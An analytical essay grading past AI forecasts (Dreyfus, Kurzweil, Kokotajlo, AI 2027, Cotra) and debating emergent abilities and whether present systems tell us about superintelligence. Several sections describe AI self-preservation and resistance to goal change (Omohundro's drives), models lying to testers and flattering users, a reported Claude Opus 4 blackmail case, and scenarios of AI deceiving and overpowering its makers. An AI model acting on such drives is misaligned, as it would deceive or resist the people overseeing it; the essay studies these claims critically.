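Dreyfus thought computers were limited by the kind of information they could use. A program that bets on horse races can take account of each horse's age, jockey and past results, but a horse may also be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. The list of facts that might matter is endless, so the program could never check them all, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. Dreyfus argued that people keep such possibilities at the edge of their awareness without listing them.

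Dreyfus found a similar problem in language. The meaning of a word depends on its context, which is made up of other words whose meanings are also unclear. A person can leave several meanings vague and settle them together, but Dreyfus argued that a computer needed every meaning fixed before it could fix any of them.

He then sorted intelligent activity into four areas and said how far digital computers could go in each.

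| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Suitable for computers | Computers do it easily |
| Simple formal | Draughts, basic logic | Suitable for computers | Computers do it easily |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Suitable only to a small extent | Programs beat the best players, and AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics |
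| Non-formal | Everyday language, riddles, ill-defined problems | "Totally intractable" | Chatbots use everyday language fluently |

Armstrong and colleagues judged in 2014 that Dreyfus had been remarkably right about the difficulty of context and ambiguity, and for the right reasons, but had gone wrong by pushing his case to extremes. They quote him as saying that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", but he wrote, slightly more boldly, that current difficulties suggested it "is near". By 2014 computers had already beaten people at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and could translate most passages understandably.

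The part of Dreyfus's paper about limits looks much worse now. In the lecture notes *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) found that neural networks outperformed humans in three of the four fields where Dreyfus had seen stagnation, all except problem solving. After the mathematical results of autumn 2026, that exception is hard to defend, at least for well-defined problems.

In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus was largely right about the kind of processing that AI needed but wrong about which machines could do it. In a later article, he and his brother Stuart distinguished two schools of AI research. One used logic to manipulate symbols, and the other simulated the interactions of neurons and relied on learning. His 1965 criticisms fit the symbolic school best. He had also quoted with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered about a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts,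 and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network. But Dreyfus added that such machines "could not be digital computers", and today's neural networks run on digital chips.

Dreyfus must have seemed unconvincing at the time, because he had no background in AI and was contradicting the people who did. Newell and Simon criticised his report vigorously, as Brey recounts, and *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft reply by the MIT researcher Seymour Papert, accused him of reviving an "old game". Armstrong and colleagues contrast his report with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. Four leading experts on computing wrote that proposal, sensibly dividing the problem into parts. They predicted a "significant advance" on at least one part, such as getting machines to use language, if ten people worked on it for a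 summer. A careful reader in 1965 would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, although his predictions proved more accurate.

Some people still think Dreyfus deserves little credit. In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog version of the 2014 assessment, one reader called him a professional naysayer. Anyone who kept saying "not soon" about AI would have been right for decades, even without understanding the subject. The post's author replied that Dreyfus had also given specific reasons, and that these had held up. This seems a good answer, because repeatedly saying "not soon" would not by itself have made him right about ambiguity.

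The same readers argued about whether "never" is a testable prediction. One counterexample would refute it, but nothing could refute Sutskever's "sooner or later", so the sceptic takes the greater risk of being proved wrong.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and computer engineer, made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge whether each had come true by 2011. The volunteers worked in random order. One judged all 172 and the others judged at least ten each, which gave 531 assessments.

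The volunteers marked 146 assessments "true", 82 "weakly true", 73 "weakly false" and 172 "false", and could not classify the other 58. By these counts, 43 per cent were true or weakly true. The paper reports 42 per cent because it adds two rounded figures. One review that Kurzweil commissioned himself found 102 of 108 predictions correct, and another found 127 of 147 correct.

| Grader | What counted as right | Share right |
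|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | "True" only | 27% |
| Volunteers | "True" or "weakly true" | 43% |
| Volunteers | The same, leaving out unclassified assessments | 48% |
| Kurzweil's reviews | 127 of 147 predictions | 86% |
| Kurzweil's reviews | 102 of 108 predictions | 94% |

Scoring rules explain some of this variation. The State of AI Report's own record also depends on the rule, and is 48 per cent if only full successes count and 57 per cent if partly correct predictions get half a mark. But no reasonable rule would raise the volunteers' results to 94 per cent.

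The lists of predictions also differed, since one reviewer may count a single prediction where another counts three, but this can't explain the whole gap either. Even if the list of 147 were the list of 172 with 25 failures removed, putting them back would lower Kurzweil's score only from 86 to 74 per cent, still far above 43. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about whether particular predictions came true. Armstrong and colleagues had told their volunteers to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone making plans in 1999, rather than whether it looked impressive in 2009. Kurzweil said that even the predictions his reviewers marked as wrong "were not all wrong".

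The nine volunteers' ratings were an imperfect standard. A separate group, whose assessment was neither randomised nor blinded, marked 57 per cent of the statements false or weakly false, compared with the volunteers' 46 per cent. Still, the two groups' ratings were much closer to each other than to Kurzweil's own, and neither group had his reputation to protect.

Whether 43 per cent is a good score depends on how bold the predictions were. Someone who predicts that computers will be faster in ten years should be right every time. Kurzweil was often more specific. He predicted, for example, that people would harvest unused computing power across the internet to create virtual supercomputers. Armstrong and colleagues found his record impressive for that reason, but admitted that it is very hard to judge years later how obvious a prediction was at the time. They trusted his model, which extended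 exponential trends in computing, more than his judgement, because his generous self-assessment suggested that he was not learning much from his mistakes.

The book also contains a story in which a woman called Molly describes her life through the coming century. Armstrong and colleagues extracted two predictions from it. The first is that people will perceive feelings in AI systems, even systems quite unlike humans. Armstrong and colleagues considered this a safe bet, since people have attributed feelings to trees and storms and became convinced in the 1960s that a simple chatbot was sentient. But this prediction is about people, and would come true whether or not any machine had feelings. The second is that social relationships will hold together a society of humans and AI systems over the long term. This one does depend on what the machines are like, and we don't yet know whether it will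 come true.

### Omohundro's "AI drives"

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems of almost any design would develop "drives" that nobody had programmed into them. One of his examples was a superintelligent computer whose only goal is to play good chess. It would have a reason to improve itself and to acquire more computing power, because both would help it play better. It would also have a reason to protect itself, because it can't play if someone switches it off. And it would resist changes to its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess.

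Part of the argument concerns utility functions, which give every outcome a number. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest average number, weighted by probability. Omohundro relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit an agent that doesn't choose this way. Suppose a program prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, three swaps will leave it with an apple again and three pennies poorer, and a trader can repeat this indefinitely. Omohundro expected an AI to notice such losses and rebuild itself as a consistent maximiser.

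Armstrong and colleagues separate a weak claim, that an AI could develop these drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim almost certainly true, because each step in the chess example makes the machine better at the goal it already has. The strong claim needs four further assumptions:

1. Most superintelligent AI systems would have different motives from a large share of humanity, or most humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.
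2. For an AI, avoiding exploitation is worth the disadvantages of becoming a strict maximiser.
3. AI systems with utility functions are similar enough for general claims about them to hold.
4. The drives would be so strong that an AI would sacrifice anything else to its goals.

Human beings are the reason for the first assumption. They are intelligent and have goals, but many turn down powerful careers and few try hard to become more rational. Omohundro cited people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his thesis, so people who don't should count as evidence against it.

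The second assumption is doubtful because a small inconsistency may do an AI very little harm. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they don't usually keep paying to repeat the same three swaps. An AI might also decide that rebuilding itself is dangerous, since it could permanently lose something it values but failed to write into its utility function. The pressure to become consistent would be greatest in a competitive environment, where others are looking for weaknesses.

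The third assumption is necessary because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. We therefore can't predict anything from the fact that an AI is a maximiser until we know something about its goals. Omohundro's conclusions are more plausible for simple goals, such as winning at chess, than for complicated ones, such as following human morality. Even with a simple goal, a system that wants more resources is dangerous only if it would harm people to get them, which is why the fourth assumption matters.

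Someone who finds each of the four assumptions 80 per cent likely should be much less confident that all four are true. If the assumptions were independent, the chance would be about 41 per cent. They are probably related, so the true figure could be higher.

Armstrong and colleagues also think the argument is stronger because critics have repeatedly proposed easy ways to avoid the danger, and supporters have found a flaw in each one. This is some evidence, but the supporters were judging objections to their own view.

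A single convincing example would confirm the weak claim. The strong claim is about designs in general, and current models are weak evidence for or against it because their behaviour partly reflects what companies choose to build. Armstrong and colleagues suggest using Omohundro's argument more modestly, as a simplified model like an economist's supply and demand curves. A designer who claims that a system is safe would then have to explain why it differs from the model.

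### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Collier (2026) interviewed him about it for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

Kokotajlo started from models that predicted text and asked what developers' obvious next steps would be. He thought they would train the models to hold conversations, then to write "notes to self" before answering, and then to work in "bureaucracies" where several copies divide up a task and check each other's work. Developers did all of this in roughly the years he expected, though they call the last two chain of thought and agent frameworks. He also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant and correctly predicted that AI would not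 yet have raised economic growth.

He was right that capable agents would appear in 2025 but wrong about how developers would make them. He expected developers to train language models on games, especially Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other. Developers mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. This error hardly matters for predicting whether agents would exist, but it matters more for predicting what they would be like, since training on a game of betrayal might well produce a different character from training on software bugs.

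Kokotajlo's essay also predicted that chatbots would learn to talk about their feelings and desires in whatever way training rewarded. Companies would first make them deny having any, and the market would then favour more interesting answers. This prediction can be checked because it concerns what chatbots say rather than what they feel. He now calls it partly right and partly wrong. The denials came first, as he expected, but companies have since taken different approaches. According to Collier, Anthropic avoids training Claude to say that it has no feelings, in case that answer is or becomes false. But she thinks Anthropic did this out of conviction rather than market pressure.

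Some of the clearest misses were about chip supply. Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse, and he overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He admits that these predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to measure how wrong he was.

He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would help divide the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. He first told Collier that he had "basically missed this". Later in the interview he said that the effect of propaganda might be exactly as large as he had predicted, or close to nothing, and that only the people running the bots would know. A reader then argued that the prediction was correct if propaganda includes chatbots that flatter their users and algorithms that choose what people see. Almost any state of the internet would fit a definition that broad. His more specific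 prediction, that the internet would divide into separate systems, was wrong.

### AI 2027 and its grades

Four years later Kokotajlo used the same method for *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. One of its two endings is a race in which superintelligent AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and included many numbers that people could check. The linguist Emily Bender, one of its critics, called it "Big Tech fan fiction" (quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026).

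Graders of the AI 2027 scenario usually compare the pace of real events with the pace in the story. A grade of 100 per cent means events are on schedule, and 50 per cent means they are moving half as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the pace at about 65 per cent in February and later raised this to 75. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the team's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent by August. Johannes Haus, a consultant who tracks 66 testable claims from the scenario, estimated about 70 per cent until a few weeks before Newsroom America's report.

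*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found that progress was about a month behind the scenario, because the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. The scenario came out in early April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six months, a pace of about 83 per cent. That is within the range that the scenario's own creators gave a year later, although a one-month delay sounds much better.

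Several choices affect the result:

- **Weighting.** The February figure averages across categories such as revenue and computing power. An average over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the graders thought was too much weight for one topic.
- **The baseline.** The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 104 per cent of the pace in the forecasters' original model, but at 66 per cent of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.
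- **Revised estimates.** AI's contribution to the speed of software research got a very low grade of 17 per cent. When Second Thoughts, a blog, discussed this figure, one of the scenario's creators replied that it was low mainly because they had changed their minds about the level at the start.
- **The list of predictions.** In August the team dropped some older predictions. These included benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, one of which had been a clear miss, and forecasts about computing power, which had mostly been on schedule. The grade could therefore have changed even if nothing in the world had.

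To its credit, the team averaged by category even though this made its own record look worse. It was less strict about its largest error, the prediction that the public would come to see AI as a much more important issue. A survey showed no such change, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raises the possibility that the team should have chosen a better measure. That may be true, but forecasters rarely raise this doubt when the result matches their prediction.

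The forecasters use these grades to predict what comes next. At a pace of 75 per cent, AI would be able to replace a company's software engineers in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate that AI's acceleration of its own progress was five months ahead of the scenario. A closely related measure had been the furthest behind in February.

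A pace below 100 per cent may not count against the forecasters because, as Todd points out, the scenario was their most likely path, and their median forecast was slower. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

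The scenario also predicted that the AI systems of 2025 would work more like employees than tools, but would be unreliable. They would tell researchers what they wanted to hear and lie in a few artificial tests. Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of this accurate, though they admit that one passage, about how training gives a model a personality and "drives", was easy to get right because it was already true in April 2025.

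Another prediction was that AI products would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo call this only a "potential counterexample", because a footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users had provoked, and Grok's was partly provoked. A reader of their post noted that the most important claims about character are the hardest to grade, because nobody can confirm that a model is "aligned", and people discover that a model is misaligned only when something goes wrong.

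Newsroom America, summarising an analysis by MIT Technology Review, reports that the scenario has predicted revenue, data centres, coding and hacking well, but social effects and regulation badly. These results cover only its early chapters. The predictions that made it famous, about superhuman systems that deceive and overpower their makers, are for dates that have not yet arrived.

### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

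Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, avoided some of these problems by giving probabilities. In January 2026 she listed ten tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance for each of the five harder ones. She published her scores as of 13 August in a later post (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

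| Task | Chance by end of 2026 | Verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but close |
| Make a simple two-hour story game | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
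| Match a top player at the card game *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not yet |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | 20% | Not yet |
| Make an excellent text adventure or story game | 20% | Not yet |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science venue | 20% | Disputed |

Cotra decided that AI had already done what her forecast described as "From scratch, write a paper", but others disagreed. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with software-checked proofs or counterexamples. Several people objected that the systems couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves, and the forecast's wording supported them. Cotra replied that she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit". She also thought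 that poor writing might stop AI from meeting the literal standard before the year ended. The autumn results strengthen the case on mathematics, but they don't show that AI can write the whole paper alone.

Either verdict on the paper would fit her probabilities quite well. Someone who gives each of five tasks a 20 per cent chance should expect one success on average. If the tasks are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance of exactly one success and a 33 per cent chance of none.

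It matters more for her conclusion that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. She expected AI to reach about five of the ten by the end of the year, which at an even rate would mean about three by mid-August. AI had clearly reached two by then. The story game makes three, and the disputed paper and birthday party would make five. So the count alone shows faster progress than she predicted only if it includes at least one of the disputed tasks, although the video was also close.

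The wording also changed slightly. In January the *Slay the Spire 2* task was to match "a top player", with some time for the AI to learn the game. In August Cotra described it as matching a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is clearer and probably easier. The change didn't affect the result, because no system had met either standard. For Pokémon, she decided afterwards that the fairest comparison was between the amounts of computation used by the AI and by the child's brain. This comparison wasn't part of the forecast, though it may be a sensible measure of learning.

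Cotra used two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, to help with the scoring. Fable answered that an AI had probably organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone reporting it. Sol answered that this probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable was also one of the systems being assessed, since it had finished a Pokémon game in June.

Cotra points out that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. A task with a clear goal, such as solving an Olympiad problem, is easier to describe in a prompt, and developers can often check success automatically and train on it. Organising a wedding is more like the ill-defined problems that Dreyfus thought computers could not handle, because suppliers don't reply, some relatives can't sit together and the couple may not know what they want. Progress on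 clearly specified tasks will therefore tend to exaggerate how fast AI is improving at everything else. Partly for this reason, Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the 10 per cent chance she had given in January that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year.

Graders can limit arguments about the spirit of a prediction by saying in advance what would change their verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each rating. Readers can still disagree with the ratings, but they can see whether the grader later changes the criteria.

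### Why people remember successful forecasts

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is well known largely because it turned out well, and an equally detailed essay that got everything wrong would probably have been forgotten. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander says that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, and *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among its foundations.

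This weakens the evidence for his skill, but how much depends on how common such skill is. Suppose 200 people wrote similar essays in 2021, and 20 of them had real insight. Say an insightful writer had a 30 per cent chance of producing an essay this accurate, and anyone else had a 2 per cent chance. We would expect six accurate essays from the insightful writers and between three and four from the rest, so about 62 per cent of the accurate essays would come from writers with real insight. If only two of the 200 had insight, the figure would fall to 13 per cent.

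When asked how much his record should make people trust *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo told Collier, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He noted that the newer scenario extends fewer years ahead but covers more technological change, including AI that automates its own development. Collecting the other scenarios that people wrote in 2021 would be the best way to find out how unusual his success was, but nobody seems to have done this.

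## Can today's systems be evidence about superintelligent ones?

In 2021 Kokotajlo started from existing language models and asked what developers would do with them next. This worked fairly well because the systems of 2026 grew out of those of 2021 in ways he could follow. It would work less well for superintelligence if Sutskever is right that such AI will be qualitatively different from anything that exists now, though how much less depends on what "qualitatively different" means.

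### Difference in kind and difference in degree

Water behaves much the same at 20, 10 and 5°C. Someone who had never seen ice could study water at all three temperatures and not learn that it freezes at 0°C.

An airliner flies about 180 times as fast as a person walks, and there is no threshold between the two speeds. The extra speed makes new things possible, such as having breakfast in London and dinner in New York on the same day, and people may reasonably call that a difference in kind. Even so, anyone in 1800 could have worked out how far a traveller would get in a day at 900 kilometres an hour.

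If superintelligence differs from present AI in kind, as ice differs from water, studying present systems could miss the property that matters most. If the difference is one of degree, as with the airliner, present systems already have the relevant properties, but it is hard to judge how far those will develop and what will follow. Sutskever didn't say which he meant. His chess example suggests a difference of degree, because the strongest programs do what weak ones do, but much better. Self-awareness sounds more like a threshold, though it might come in degrees too.

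### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of the evidence about thresholds in AI comes from language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The paper takes the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and collects dozens of examples. In one, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no short sums right, such as three-digit additions, but scores jumped in the version with about 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion, so the threshold depended on the model as well as the task.

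In one case, a weaker system misled the experts who built it. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no major change in design, later beat chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps might be a "mirage" caused by the way researchers score answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, marking each answer right or wrong can produce a sharp jump even when the probability the model gives to the right words improves smoothly. Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this themselves. On six of their tasks, the models' predictions were improving at sizes where scores were still close to chance.

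Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets the answer right with probability p¹⁰. For an answer with a hundred steps, the probability is p¹⁰⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step answer correct | Hundred-step answer correct |
|---|---|---|
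| 80% | 11% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will almost always fail on answers that take a hundred steps, but at 99.9 per cent it will succeed about nine times out of ten. A forecaster who measured the accuracy of each step could have predicted this jump. Someone who looked only at the final answers might conclude that the model had gained a new ability, rather than become more reliable at one it already had. The jump still matters in practice, because a program with one wrong line may not run at all.

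The arithmetic doesn't explain why accuracy per step improves, or when it will improve next. It also assumes that a model never corrects itself. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right, but finds and repairs half of its mistakes, performs as if it got 95 per cent right, which raises its success on ten-step answers from 35 to 60 per cent. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to tasks with only one step. Wei and colleagues also found jumps on tasks where the model only had to choose the right label, so they called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation".

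Later work supports them on this point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at successive stages of training on two multiple-choice exams. It used ordinary marking and two smooth measures, one of which was the probability that a model gave to the correct choice. On all three, the models improved only after their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also questions the rule Schaeffer and his co-authors used to identify jumps. The total improvement had to be about 100 times the median difference between models, which is so strict that few improvements would count as jumps.

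The clearest recent evidence of a real threshold comes from very small models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers published saved versions from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size trained from different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The copies that learned to do this learned it suddenly, at different points in training. Some of the small ones never learned it, but all ten copies of each of the two largest sizes did.

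Smooth scoring didn't remove these jumps. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between one saved version and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. At the same time, several of the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words it draws on, took on new patterns. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns from up to 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump. This produced most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the jump.

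*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, distinguishes between jumps that come from the choice of measure and jumps that occur when a new mechanism forms inside the network. Both seem to occur. The number task involves a new mechanism, which makes it more like freezing than like the airliner, although Pythia is tiny by current standards. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers also use "emergent" for any ability that developers didn't train for. Such an ability may well develop gradually.

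New abilities are still hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict large models' performance on particular tasks from the pretraining loss of smaller models. The results closely followed a linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Prediction works better under controlled conditions, where accuracy often follows a simple curve as computing power increases, according to work cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that particular abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are.

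### What was regular in recent progress

Pretraining loss is the measure researchers have most often found to improve smoothly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the whole industry should use this measure to compare models and set safety standards. On his scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

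The fall in pretraining loss sped up in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, compared with one year at the later rate.

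Some of the recent progress may have been delayed and then arrived all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. One of its executives described the model it finished around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. Loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. If gw is right, this slower average may be a better guide to the future than the recent rate. The figures also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample was small.

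Loss also turned out to be a poor guide to what models could do. Mowshowitz observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Someone who knew in 2023 that OpenAI's loss was about to level off might have predicted stagnation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response to Pachocki, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

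Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same loss still improve about half as fast as the best ones. The plausible range is 35 to 75 per cent, so a forecaster who tracked only loss would miss much of the progress.

Measures of capability also changed trend, but at a different time. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at that point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

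*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, looks at the companies separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's trend was fairly straight before and after its speedup. The blogger suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic took up later. If so, each company got a single boost from a new method, and Anthropic's speedup is weaker evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development.

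Progress in these years was therefore regular as long as developers kept using the same methods. Anyone extending a trend to superintelligence has to assume either that methods will not change again or that the effects of any changes will cancel out.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Whether evidence carries over matters most for safety, because developers can test a system safely only while it is too weak to do much harm. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that reassuring behaviour at that stage is little reason to trust a system that could overpower us. Companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so we should expect them to seem friendly whatever their goals are. Engineers can also try out their ideas only on systems that can't yet kill everyone or resist correction, but those ideas have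 to work on the first system that can.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues compare the book's reasoning to suspecting a coworker of poisoning the homemade cookies they bring in. One can imagine many bad motives for sharing cookies, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence.

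The three critics co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open their essay by acknowledging that people accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They would lose a great deal if governments accepted the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares are selling a book and work at an institute that has warned of this danger for years. Both sides have a stake in the answer, so their arguments need checking on their merits.

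Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the friendliness of today's systems is weak evidence about superintelligent ones when companies train for it. For the same reason, the agents now on sale are weak evidence that intelligence brings agency. The cookie comparison doesn't change this. We trust coworkers because long experience has shown that hardly any people poison their colleagues, but nobody has experience of superintelligent AI.

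But Yudkowsky and Soares also treat bad behaviour as support for their theory. In the book's online appendix, they list cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and claim that these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Bad behaviour can be stronger evidence than good behaviour, because it appears despite training. But if incidents like these support the theory, their absence would have counted against it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the theory predicts only occasional incidents, but then they need to say how many it predicts and how few would count against it.

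Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem, because it is hard to see what would count against a theory of "human drives". They say that the incidents are more human than alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, but a model that learned from human writing will nearly always resemble some human. They accept that models act in alien ways when users give them strange inputs designed to make them misbehave, but dismiss this because a superintelligence would probably not face such inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as unrepresentative in much the same way.

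The charge of unfalsifiability also fits badly with the rest of the critics' essay. If the theory predicts that people would by now have caught AI systems plotting, as the critics say, then it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. If it makes no such prediction, the absence of plots is not evidence against it. Their better point is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models so capable and so easy to make friendly, then said their theory had always been compatible with such models. A theory that fits any outcome may still be true, but its fit with the evidence gives little reason to be confident in it, and the book's claim that safe goals are "vanishingly unlikely" requires a lot of confidence.

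On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader defended the book against Barnett and colleagues by arguing that the case for AI risk has to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Logic can show that a danger is possible, but showing that it is likely also requires premises about how training shapes goals, and present systems can provide evidence about those. Another defender called the debate about alien preferences a red herring, since a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. This seems right, and it makes the critics' point that AI misbehaviour looks human less reassuring.

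### Gradual progress and the first real test

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between systems too weak to resist control and systems strong enough to destroy us. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. They argue that AI will pass through a similar middle range, where people will be able to notice problems and fix them.

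Gradual progress helps only if problems become visible along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons that wait until they are fully grown to burn their captors, so slower growth would not protect the captors. The analogy assumes that no dragon attacks too early. If some did, slow growth would give the captors many failed attacks to learn from.

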